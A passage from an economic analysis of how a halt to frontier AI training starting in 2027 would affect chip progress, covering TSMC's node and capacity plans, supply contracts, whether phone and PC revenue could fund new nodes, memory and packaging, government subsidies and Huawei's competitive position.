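| Process node | About 6 years | Around 2031, with the node after A14 |
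| New lithography | 10 years or more | Late 2030s |

New nodes also take years to reach AI chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 came out about two years after TSMC began volume production of the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes they were based on, and Rubin came out almost four years after 3 nm. With similar lags of two to four years, AI chips would move to 2 nm between 2027 and 2029 and to A14 between 2030 and 2032. A cut that delayed the node after A14 would not affect AI chips until about 2033.

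That lag may be shrinking. TSMC reports that more customers are taking part in the development of A14 than took part in 2 nm at the same stage. If AI chip designers adopt new nodes sooner, they will feel both the benefits of finished research and the effects of a research cut earlier.

### TSMC's plans if a halt began in 2027

TSMC described its plans on an October 2026 earnings call, which 张 transcribed in *台积电法说会*. The table compares those plans with what TSMC would already have done by January 2027.

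| Year | TSMC's plan | Position in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $60–64 billion of capital expenditure | Spent |
| 2027 | More than double annual 2 nm capacity, open 3 nm factories in Tainan and Arizona, and start trial production of A14 | Factories built or nearly built, A14 in late development |
| 2028 | Produce A14 in volume, and open more 3 nm factories in Tainan and Japan | Most A14 research done, much of the factory spending still to come |
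| 2030 | Start using High-NA lithography | Machines exist, but TSMC still has to develop its process for them |

By then TSMC would have paid for most of the research behind the transistors that AI chips will use until about 2032. The same is true of the High-NA machine itself, but not of the work needed to use it cheaply. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, explained the 2030 date by saying that the technology will be mature and cheap enough for volume production by then. A machine that costs twice as much is harder to justify when there are fewer wafers to print, so a long halt could easily push that date back.

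However, chipmakers must also build enough factories to use the research they finish. TSMC could complete A14 on schedule and then install half the capacity it had planned. Phone makers might buy most of the early output, leaving AI chip designers to wait or pay more. A dollar might then buy fewer A14 chips than it would have if TSMC had built the planned capacity. A halt could therefore affect price-performance as early as 2028, before any cut in research has an effect.

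The spending at risk is large. TSMC expects its capital expenditure from 2026 to 2028 to be well above the total for the previous three years. It has not given a budget for 2027, but analysts expect about $75 billion on average, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion. TSMC could pay for this through a bad year. It had $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough for about two years of spending at the 2026 rate. In the third quarter, its operations brought in more than twice as much cash as it spent on factories and machines.

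### What would delay the cuts

Some contracts would require buyers to keep paying after orders stopped. The strongest kind is take-or-pay, in which a buyer has to pay for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't want the goods. Nvidia's supply commitments were about $50 billion in October 2025 and $95 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune and Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, and they have since reached $390 billion. Nvidia made these commitments to its suppliers, so a halt would affect TSMC and the memory makers later than it would affect Nvidia.

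SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years, and SK Hynix is already discussing longer ones with some customers, as 杨 (2026) reported in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Epoch AI mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV machines in them. A memory maker would lose little by finishing a line its customers had paid for.

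It is hard to predict how well such agreements would hold in a halt. A supplier with a five-year contract can insist on payment, but it also wants to sell to the same hyperscalers in the sixth year, so it may agree to smaller or later deliveries. The contracts also protect only production, so SK Hynix could honor all of them and still cancel research on the memory it would have sold in 2032.

ASML also had a backlog of €38.8 billion in orders at the end of 2025, according to eeNews Europe. That is about 19 months of machine sales at that year's rate. A quarter of its revenue comes from servicing and upgrading machines customers already own, and that income would continue as long as the machines were running.

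Cash would also give companies time. Samsung and SK Hynix together hold more than 329 trillion won ($223 billion) (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix Cash Hits $223B*). SK Hynix's 114.5 trillion won would pay for more than nine years of R&D at its early 2026 rate of spending.

Competition probably protects chip research better than contracts or cash do. Under a full research halt, companies serving existing models would still want the cheapest tokens, so a designer that skipped a generation could lose those customers to Google or AMD. No designer can safely slow down alone, even though all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. TSMC has less competition at the leading edge, so it is freer to stretch out its schedule, though Wei said on the October call that it does not intend to leave business to others.

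### What would speed them up

Companies can cancel a factory easily until construction starts. A halt in January 2027 would come six months before SK Hynix plans to break ground on Y2, which costs more than the company's total capital expenditure in 2025. SK Hynix has also moved the planned opening of its fourth factory in Yongin, South Korea, from 2045 up to 2033. Its board could vote to delay the opening again without wasting any construction work.

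TSMC would notice a downturn early. It talks to its customers' customers about how many chips they need, and sends its own teams to check how quickly American data centers are going up and whether they have enough power. This should make TSMC less likely to overbuild, but it also means a halt could affect its plans within months, well before its revenue fell.

Shareholders might want faster cuts than managers do. SK Hynix's shares fell in July after a record quarter because the results missed high expectations and added to fears that AI investment was losing momentum (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix shatters Q2 earnings record amid AI peak concerns*). The company now plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, roughly 15 times its 2025 R&D budget. In a halt, managers could reduce these payments to protect research, or investors could press them to cut research to protect the payments.

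The expected length of the halt matters more than any of this, because a company that starts developing a process node today is planning for sales in the 2030s. If it expects AI labs to be buying again by then, a year without their orders is no reason to stop. If it expects them to stay away for ten years, it should cut its longest projects first, even though the effects of those cuts will take the longest to appear.

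### One year and ten years

Suppose a halt lasts all of 2027. Nvidia's next accelerators would be in late design, and the generation after that would go on sale when the labs were buying again. Canceling either would save Nvidia little compared with its profit and put its whole market at risk. TSMC would have its new factories nearly finished and A14 in trial production. The most likely damage would be a delay in planning more factories. If companies waited a year before committing to new sites, chips would be scarcer around 2029 or 2030. Performance per dollar would hardly change during the halt, apart from any discounts.

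If frontier training were halted from 2027 to the end of 2036, AI accelerators would be much the same for the first three years as they would have been without a halt. From about 2030, buyers would get accelerators that Nvidia had designed with a smaller budget and for a different market, and from about 2033, better transistors might also arrive later. If price-performance grew by 30% a year for four years and by 15% a year for the next six, it would rise 6.6-fold over the decade, compared with 13.8-fold if growth stayed at 30%. If growth fell to 15% immediately, the rise would be 4.0-fold, so the four-year delay would make the final chips 1.6 times better value than an immediate slowdown would.

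The same lead times apply when a halt ends. If TSMC postponed a node in 2030, it couldn't deliver that node in 2037 just because customers suddenly wanted it, and if Nvidia broke up a design team, rebuilding it would take years. After a ten-year halt, developers would probably face several years of slower hardware progress. This supports RobertM's point that much of the work has to happen in sequence.

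A temporary halt that governments kept renewing would fall between the two cases. If chip companies expected each renewal to be the last, they would keep funding research in the expectation that customers would return, until they or their investors lost patience. That would produce a larger hardware overhang than a ten-year halt announced at the start.

### AI as a tool for designing chips

AI also contributes directly to chip progress because chip companies use AI models in their own research. ASML says it uses AI to bring new products to market sooner. In 2025 it bought a stake of about 11% in the French developer Mistral AI, partly because Mistral's model can help write the software for ASML's machines. The stake cost €1.3 billion, equal to more than a quarter of ASML's annual R&D budget. TSMC offers customers design procedures that use machine learning to create and check chip layouts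 faster. In January 2026, Nvidia had $27 billion of multi-year cloud contracts to support its R&D, though much of that computing probably goes to training its own models.

These amounts show that the companies take AI tools seriously, but they are weak evidence of how much the tools speed up chip improvement. The best evidence comes from individual tasks. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in a matrix-multiplication circuit, and that Google would use the simpler circuit in an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%, because speeding up one step of a long process may barely change the whole.

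Chip development has many steps that better software can't speed up much, such as building a clean room or running test wafers through a factory. But if AI shortened the time between accelerator generations from 24 months to 20, with the same improvement in each, price-performance would improve by 37% a year instead of 30%. Nobody has yet shown that AI is doing this.

The gains already made with AI would remain if models stopped improving. AlphaEvolve found its improvements with Gemini 2.0, now an old model, by generating and testing many candidates. Chip companies could keep doing that with existing models, and in a full research halt they could rent the computing more cheaply. Some tools don't depend on frontier models at all. In 2022 Nvidia described a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that laid out most of a library of basic circuits in a few days, work that had previously taken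 about ten people most of a year.

A freeze would remove the contribution of models that don't exist yet. Engineers would spend a few years learning to use the present ones, and after that those models would probably add less and less. A cap on the size of training runs would do less harm here, because developers could keep improving models below the limit.

The 30% baseline comes from years when human engineers did nearly all the work. If better AI models would have sped up chip design in the 2030s, a long halt would give up that extra progress too, even if no chip company cut its research budget. The gap between a world with a halt and one without would then be larger than the baseline implies.

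## Whether phones, PCs and other products could pay for leading-edge chips

If AI orders collapsed, phone and PC makers would still want better processors. Customers outside AI buy most leading-edge logic, the processor chips made on the newest process nodes, so they could keep paying for better transistors, though progress would probably be slower. They buy very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging.

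### AI's share of TSMC's business

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, compared with over 90% of HBM and CoWoS packaging. High-performance computing (HPC) brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, but HPC's share of revenue is not the same as AI's share.

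The difference is mainly due to the breadth of the HPC category, which also includes processors for desktops, laptops and servers, as well as networking chips, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*. HPC made up 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to the company's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), while AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage. Other HPC products therefore brought in around 40% of revenue.

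Most of the remaining gap, between 12% and the high teens, comes from comparing wafers with revenue. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four designers used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers. At $17,500 to $20,000 each, those wafers brought TSMC $7 billion to $8 billion, or about 6% of its revenue. Advanced packaging brought in nearly another 10%, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, and most of that was for AI chips. Wafers and packaging together come to about 15%, and smaller designers' AI chips could explain the rest.

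AI's share of TSMC's revenue has also grown since 2025. If AI accounted for all the growth in HPC revenue between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, it supplied about a third of TSMC's revenue in the latter period. That is probably too high for accelerators alone, but AI data centers also need ordinary processors and networking chips, which Epoch AI's 12% leaves out. If a third is right, TSMC would lose about 23% of its expected revenue, instead of 12%, in the central case for a full research halt, where AI chip orders fall 69% below plan.

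### AI chips move to 3 nm

Until recently, most AI chips used an older node than the best phone chips. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC made 3 nm chips for customers such as Apple and MediaTek, while Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 still belonged to the 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 all use 3 nm.

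That change gives AI chips a much larger share of the newer node's output. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts world output in 2025 at about 2.4 million 5 nm wafers and 1.4 million 3 nm wafers. The 400,000 wafers that went into AI chips equal 17% of the 5 nm total but 28% of the 3 nm total, so AI's share would rise even if designers ordered no more wafers. They are ordering more, and TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers rose from $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to roughly $13 billion a year later.

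If AI orders fell now, TSMC would have more spare 3 nm capacity than it would have had in 2025. But a 3 nm factory can make phone processors as well as GPUs, so TSMC could offer the spare wafers to phone and PC makers at lower prices. TSMC can also shift some capacity between nodes, as Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

TSMC also expects both phones and AI to drive demand for 2 nm chips, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, and phone and AI customers are already designing chips for A14, the successor to 2 nm.

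### How phones and PCs paid for earlier nodes

For decades, sales of PC processors paid for Intel's new manufacturing processes. Sales of phone chips later did the same for TSMC. Apple put 7 nm chips in iPhones in 2018, 5 nm chips in 2020 and 3 nm chips in 2023, each time well before Nvidia used the same generation for a data-center GPU.

Phone processors suit a new node because they are small. A new process leaves many defects on each wafer, and one defect can ruin a die. In a simple model:

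share of dies that work = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At 0.2 defects per cm², 82% of 1 cm² phone processors work, but only 20% of 8 cm² GPU dies do. Halving the defect rate raises these yields to 90% and 45%. Phone makers could therefore buy large numbers of wafers while TSMC was still improving the process. AI chip designers adopted it later, after phone buyers had largely paid for its development.

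Phones still bring in enough money to pay for leading-edge chips. In 2020, when TSMC began making 5 nm chips in volume, its total revenue was about NT$1.34 trillion, and nearly half came from smartphones. In the first half of 2026, smartphones brought in NT$577 billion, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). At that rate, smartphones would bring in about NT$1.15 trillion a year, almost as much as TSMC's total revenue in 2020.

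But new nodes have become more expensive. TSMC doesn't publish the cost of developing one, but its whole R&D budget sets an upper limit. According to TSMC (2026), it spent $4.46 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would spend about $27 billion over the three years between nodes. Factories cost even more. In July TSMC announced an extra $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei expected to pay for four or more plants, so each could cost up to $25 billion. By comparison, TSMC's revenue from smartphones is about $37 billion a year.

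### A break-even calculation

TSMC spent 6.5% of its revenue on R&D in 2025, down from 7.1% in 2024, according to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The table applies the 6.5% rate to revenue from different groups of customers and compares the results with the $4.46 billion TSMC spent on R&D in the first half of 2026. TSMC doesn't report PC revenue separately, so the table includes two guesses for it.

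| Customers who remain | Revenue in half a year ($ billion) | R&D at 6.5% ($ billion) | Share of actual R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones only | 18.3 | 1.2 | 27% |
| Smartphones and PCs, if PCs are a tenth of HPC | 23.1 | 1.5 | 34% |
| Smartphones and PCs, if PCs are a quarter of HPC | 30.3 | 2.0 | 44% |
| Everyone except AI customers, if AI is a third of revenue | 50.7 | 3.3 | 74% |

At its usual R&D spending rate of 6.5% of revenue, TSMC would need about $69 billion of revenue in half a year to fund its present R&D budget. Smartphones bring in $18 billion, so PCs would have to bring in about $50 billion, which is more than TSMC earned from its entire high-performance computing (HPC) category. Phones and PCs therefore could not pay for its present R&D at that rate.

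However, TSMC could spend a larger share of its revenue. If PCs make up a quarter of HPC revenue, its present budget would be 15% of its revenue from phones and PCs, about the share that ASML already spends. If PCs make up a tenth, it would be 19%.

TSMC's accounts suggest it could afford either. Suppose it had lost every customer except phone and PC makers at the start of 2026, but kept its prices and its full R&D budget. Depreciation on its factories would have stayed the same, and other manufacturing costs would have fallen in line with sales. TSMC would still have made an operating profit of $2 billion to $8 billion in the first half of the year, compared with the $45 billion it actually made.

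TSMC would also have had some money for factories. Depreciation uses no cash, so operations would have brought in roughly $27 billion to $38 billion a year before tax, about half of its capital budget this year. It would have had to build far less, but having so few customers would also have greatly reduced the capacity it needed.

Losing all those customers is an extreme case, because a halt wouldn't stop people buying cars, ordinary servers or networking equipment. Losing only AI customers would be closer to a general AI downturn, and even then there would probably be some orders for inference chips. But the calculation optimistically assumes that TSMC could hold its prices with much of its capacity idle.

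### Would new nodes stop or just slow down?

Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, is more pessimistic. In *AI helped save the chip industry*, Kumar (2025) argues that AI has only delayed chipmakers' economic problems. Each new process costs more to develop and improves performance less. Outside AI, customers don't want to pay more for chips and have little use for many of the technologies in AI processors. Kumar concludes that advanced chipmaking will become unsustainable unless the industry finds another reason for people to buy expensive chips.

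Kumar also thought AI progress might already be stalling, and pointed to reports that Microsoft, Meta and others were cutting orders. TSMC now expects its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44%, so that part now looks wrong. But the argument about what would happen without AI doesn't depend on it.

TSMC's figures support the point about smaller gains. Chips made on A14 will run 10% to 15% faster than 2 nm chips at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and will fit nearly 20% more transistors in the same area. If an A14 wafer costs over 20% more than a 2 nm wafer and has a similar defect rate, each transistor will cost more.

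Kumar's claim about buyers is weaker, at least for expensive phones. A $20,000 wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 mm², so each costs about $31 before allowing for defects. Raising the wafer price by half would add $16 per phone. Apple could easily pay that on a $1,000 phone in return for better battery life. The increase would be too much for a company selling $150 phones, but such a company has less need for the newest node.

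However, customers sometimes reject a node. In the first half of 2026, TSMC's 28 nm and 16 nm nodes, both over ten years old, still brought in 6% to 7% of wafer revenue each. The 20 nm node between them brought in 0.1%, because most customers soon moved to 16 nm, which had better transistors. GlobalFoundries, another foundry, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because too few customers would have used it to justify the cost.

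These cases show that a company can lose money on a node or drop out of the race, but they don't show that all progress would stop. TSMC could wait longer between nodes and collect more revenue from each one. If a node always takes the same total amount of R&D and TSMC keeps spending 6.5% of its revenue, then:

years between nodes = 3 ÷ share of the present R&D budget

Without AI customers, TSMC would have 74% of its current budget and would introduce a node about every four years instead of every three. With only phone and PC customers, each node would take seven to nine years. Doubling the share of revenue spent on R&D would halve those times. TSMC could also offer cheaper improvements to existing nodes. For example, A13, planned for 2029, shrinks A14 chips by about 6% with little redesign.

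Slower progress in nodes would have a limited effect on AI chips. Cutting power by 25% to 30% every three years improves efficiency by 10% to 13% a year. If the same cut took six years, efficiency would improve by 5% to 6% a year. AI chips would lose several percentage points of annual progress, but the baseline improvement in price-performance is 30% a year, and most of that comes from sources other than new nodes.

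Kumar's fear becomes more realistic if slower progress gives people less reason to replace their phones. TSMC would then have less revenue to develop the next node, which would arrive even later, and rising development costs would add to the delay. But if the halt lasted ten years or less, longer waits between nodes seem much more likely than an end to new nodes. TSMC has already done most of the research for A14, and the phone market is large enough to pay for at least one more node after that.

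### Phones, cars, games and science in 2026

The phone and PC markets have had a difficult year. On the July call, Wei said that higher component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% from the first quarter to the second, then rose 10% in the third. First-half smartphone revenue was 19% higher than a year earlier, but the number of phones sold may not have grown as much, because TSMC also earns more when phone makers switch to more expensive wafers.

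Component prices are high partly because demand for AI servers has helped make memory scarce. If a halt reduced that demand, memory would become cheaper, and so would phones and PCs. Higher sales of these devices would then replace some of TSMC's lost AI revenue, which the break-even calculation doesn't account for.

Car chips would do little to fund leading-edge logic. They brought in about 4% of TSMC's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of them use older nodes. TSMC's planned factory in Germany, for example, will use mature nodes to serve carmakers and industrial customers. Self-driving cars need faster processors, but they are also an AI product.

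Games matter more to Nvidia than to TSMC. Everything outside data centers, including games, makes up about 7% of Nvidia's revenue, or $8 billion in the October 2026 quarter. That wouldn't cover the company's $9.2 billion of operating expenses, even if the chips cost nothing to make. But $8 billion a quarter is $32 billion a year, more than Nvidia's revenue in 2022, when it launched the H100 and spent about $7 billion on R&D. Games and Nvidia's other smaller businesses could therefore support a serious chip designer, though it would be smaller than Nvidia is now and would put much of its work into graphics instead of AI.

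Scientific computing is far too small a market to replace AI in paying for leading-edge chips. The largest US government supercomputers have cost about $600 million each, roughly what Nvidia's data-center business now takes in every half day. Many scientific programs also need 64-bit arithmetic, so chips improved for science would not necessarily be much better for AI.

### Memory and packaging have few other buyers

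AMD introduced HBM in a gaming card in 2015, but ordinary graphics memory was cheaper and games didn't need the extra bandwidth. In 2025 the four big AI chip designers took more than 90% of an HBM supply worth about $32 billion. That left about $3 billion for everyone else, little more than the whole market was worth in the first quarter of 2024.

China could be a large buyer of HBM if the United States relaxed its export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before new rules cut off that trade. But most Chinese buyers also want HBM for AI, so their orders would help memory makers if the halt applied only in the West but would do little if it were worldwide.

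Development of the memory cells inside HBM is safer, because they use the same basic technology as ordinary memory (DRAM). HBM brought in about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in late 2024, and memory for phones, PCs, ordinary servers and other products brought in the rest. Buyers of that other memory would keep paying for denser cells. They have no reason to pay for taller stacks or for base dies customized for one company's accelerator, so a long halt would threaten those parts of HBM research most.

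Packaging research would be even more vulnerable to a loss of AI orders. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Customers other than the four AI designers used 15% to 20% of the 2025 capacity, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC could have served all of them with the equipment it had in 2023, so it would need no new CoWoS lines for years if it served only them.

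According to 张, TSMC already makes packages with five times the area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. Phones and PCs don't need packages that large. But PC and server processors combine several dies in smaller packages, so some packaging research would continue without AI.

After a long halt, transistors might therefore have improved a lot, but HBM and packaging much less. AI chip designers could still build chips that did more arithmetic per dollar, which would help training more than inference.

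## Whether government funding would fill the gap

Governments already spend tens of billions of dollars on the chip industry, and they could continue if AI companies stopped ordering chips. But they spend most of that money on factories, mainly to bring production into their own countries. They spend much less on research than chip companies do, and little of the public research money goes to high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, which have few buyers outside AI.

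### What governments pay for

| Program | Factories | Research | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act and tax credit | $39 billion, plus a 35% tax credit | $11 billion | $13.1 billion of factory money paid out by April, most research awards canceled |
| EU Chips Act | Over €52 billion, public and private | €3.3 billion of EU money | Successor proposed in June, with no budget yet |
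| China's third chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) for both | – | Buying stakes in packaging, equipment and AI chip companies |
| Japan's support for Rapidus | ¥250 billion of share purchases | ¥2.35 trillion ($15 billion) | 2 nm production due in fiscal 2027 |
| South Korea, large companies | 20% tax credit | 30–40% tax credit | In force |
| Taiwan | 5% tax credit on new machines | 25% tax credit | In force until 2029 |

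The CHIPS Act figures come from *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Department of Commerce has awarded factory grants to 24 companies for 49 projects. Intel received $7.9 billion of the $13.1 billion paid out by April.

The US tax credit may be worth more than the grants. In 2025, Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the cost of a chip factory and its machines. If all of TSMC's extra $100 billion for Arizona qualified, TSMC would get $35 billion, nearly as much as the CHIPS Act set aside in grants for all factories in the country. But a company gets the credit only if it builds, so if a halt led TSMC to cancel half of that investment, the credit would also fall by half. Construction also has to begin by the end of 2026, a deadline Congress left unchanged when it raised the credit, so factories first planned during a halt would qualify only if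 Congress extended it.

Tax credits for research have a similar weakness. They make research cheaper in good and bad years, but a company that loses money in a slump has no tax bill to reduce.

Europe's €52 billion includes the companies' own investment, according to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), which proposes the successor law. Funding for that law is still undecided, but the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants at least €20 billion for 2028 to 2034.

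Japan is the exception, because most of its support for Rapidus, a foundry started in 2022, counts as research aid. Arab News reports that the latest payment was ¥631.5 billion ($3.96 billion). The government is also considering raising its stake in the company to ¥650 billion by 2029, which would help Rapidus borrow about ¥2 trillion from banks (Kwon, 2026, *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*).

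The next table puts public research money beside the research budgets of four chip companies.

| Research money | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 18.5 |
| TSMC, 2025 | 7.9 |
| ASML, 2025 | 5.3 |
| SK Hynix, 2025 | 4.7 |
| Japan's aid to Rapidus, fiscal 2026 | 4.0 |
| CHIPS Act research, if spent evenly over five years | 2.2 |
| EU Chips Act research, EU money only | about 0.7 |
| CHIPS Act research, as actually spent | 0.13 |

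The Commerce Department spent $507 million of its $11 billion research fund in the fund's first four years. Nvidia spent about that much on research every ten days in 2025.

In the central case for a full research halt, Nvidia's research budget would be about 43% below plan and TSMC's about 8% below. At 2025 budgets, the combined gap would be roughly $8.6 billion a year. The CHIPS Act fund could have covered a quarter of that if Commerce had spent the money on schedule and given it all to those two companies, but neither condition is realistic. Over 90% of the gap would be at Nvidia, and few politicians would want to subsidize a company that made $77.5 billion in operating profit in one quarter.

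### Why more factories need not mean better chips

Subsidized factories usually make chips that other factories already make. TSMC plans to open a 3 nm plant in Arizona in 2027, about five years after it began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan. The plant will make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but it won't increase the number of transistors that fit on a chip.

It will also make those transistors slightly more expensive. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's first Arizona factory cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. This would add little to the production cost of an AI chip. The two logic dies in an Nvidia B200 cost about $900, so a 20% increase would add about $180 to the chip's $6,400 production cost, or less than 3%.

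Much of the money goes to projects unrelated to processors. Of the nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026, seven produce materials such as rare earths and magnets. The other two make or package power semiconductors, which control electric current rather than perform calculations.

Subsidies can still lower prices if they create more capacity than customers need, which would be more likely after a halt. Foundries would then compete for orders, and chip designers would pay less per wafer. But the discount would reduce the foundries' revenue, and some of that loss would come out of their spending on later research.

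Companies also abandon subsidized factories when they can't see who would buy the chips. In 2025 Intel canceled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, although the German government had promised about €10 billion towards it. The European Commission warns in its review of its first Chips Act that new capacity may be underused without reliable demand. This risk exists even during the current boom, and a halt would increase it.

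### Keeping rivals and toolmakers in business

The better argument for subsidies is that they would preserve companies and skills through a slump. A chip engineer who leaves for another industry may never come back, and a toolmaker that goes bankrupt takes years to replace.

Subsidies for chip factories support some research indirectly, because factories buy machines from companies that do research. If a subsidized foundry bought $1 billion of ASML's machines and ASML spent its usual 14% of revenue on research, about $140 million would go to research. This estimate is generous, since ASML's research budget has grown more slowly than its sales.

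Some public money also goes directly to frontier chip technology. The EU's first Chips Act set up five pilot lines, where companies and researchers can try out new processes. One of them, at the Belgian research center imec, is a €2.5 billion project for transistors smaller than today's 2 nm generation. In the United States, the Commerce Department has awarded $150 million to xLight, a company that wants to use a particle accelerator as the light source for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. If that works, chipmakers could print fine patterns more cheaply on every kind of leading-edge chip.

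Rival foundries might matter most, because if Intel, Samsung and Rapidus kept going, TSMC would be less free to respond to a halt by waiting longer between process nodes. Japan's research payment to Rapidus for fiscal 2026 equals about 44% of TSMC's research spending at its early 2026 rate, which is a lot for a company with no mass production. Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reports that the government funding will support 1.4 nm research as well as 2 nm production.

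Rapidus plans to start 2 nm production about two years after TSMC did. It would compete seriously with TSMC only if it reached good yields and found large customers, and it has yet to do either. Japan's industry ministry, METI, calls the project one that "cannot afford to fail", so the government would probably keep funding it if frontier AI training were halted, though the banks might be less willing to.

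### China's reasons for funding chips

China would have strong reasons to keep funding AI chips even if other countries stopped frontier training. US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators, the machines to make them and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This gives Chinese suppliers a protected market for whatever they can make themselves.

China's policy of funding its chip industry also predates the AI boom. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 130 billion yuan, and a second in 2019, with about 200 billion. A third, set up in 2024 with money from the finance ministry and state banks, is larger than either (Fortune, 2024).

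The first two funds concentrated on building factories. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reports that the third has moved to advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips. One of its main deals put 450 million yuan (about $60 million) into a company that makes machines for stacking chips and bonding the layers of HBM. These technologies would lose the most funding elsewhere in a halt, but the deals are small. The earlier funds also had notable failures and corruption scandals, so the headline sums overstate how much useful research China gets.

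### Where Huawei stands

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI compared Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, with Nvidia's B300, using an assumed price for the Huawei chip.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 4-bit operations per second per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion |
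| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

A dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei, but about the same memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips are therefore better value for generating text than for training. In practice Nvidia's advantage is probably larger, because its software uses more of each chip's capacity.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia produces 23 million H100e. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use HBM made in China. Most of the others will use slower memory or HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

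The shortage shows in Huawei's own data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the size of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists its capacity as 81,000 H100e and its power as 170 megawatts, or under 500 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia's GB300s provide over 1,100 per megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei can partly make up for inefficient chips by using more power, but only if it can make enough chips.

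Huawei has also put off selling its chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). So it can't push down prices in other countries for now.

### Whether catching up would move the frontier

Huawei could improve its chips quickly for years without offering more performance per dollar than the best chip already available. It plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, reaching four times the Ascend 950's speed in late 2028. If the price stayed at $20,000, that chip would offer about 0.4 trillion 4-bit operations per second per dollar, slightly more than the B300 offers today. Nvidia's Rubin probably does better already. That price is also unlikely to hold, because most of Huawei's gain has to come from larger or additional dies.

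The reason is that Huawei's foundry, SMIC, can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects it to be stuck at the equivalent of a 5 nm process until at least 2030. By then Huawei hopes to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A cheap way to get denser chips from old machines would be useful everywhere, especially if a halt had slowed the development of new process nodes. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in 2028, on a much better process.

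If Chinese funding kept Huawei's performance per dollar growing by 30% a year while growth in Nvidia's slowed to 15%, Huawei would need ten years to close a 3.4-fold gap. China could therefore start to lead on price-performance near the end of a ten-year halt, but not much sooner, and Nvidia could delay this by cutting its margin.

China could affect the quantity of chips sooner. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia is making this year. If China had not joined the halt, its developers could use those chips immediately.

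A halt could also weaken China's incentive to fund its own chipmakers. With American labs buying less, Nvidia would have chips to spare and would press Washington to let it sell them to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Chinese developers tend to prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so Huawei would lose customers. Beijing might respond by limiting imports, because it has lost access to American chips before and has good reason to fear losing it again.

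### How the US military paid for early chips

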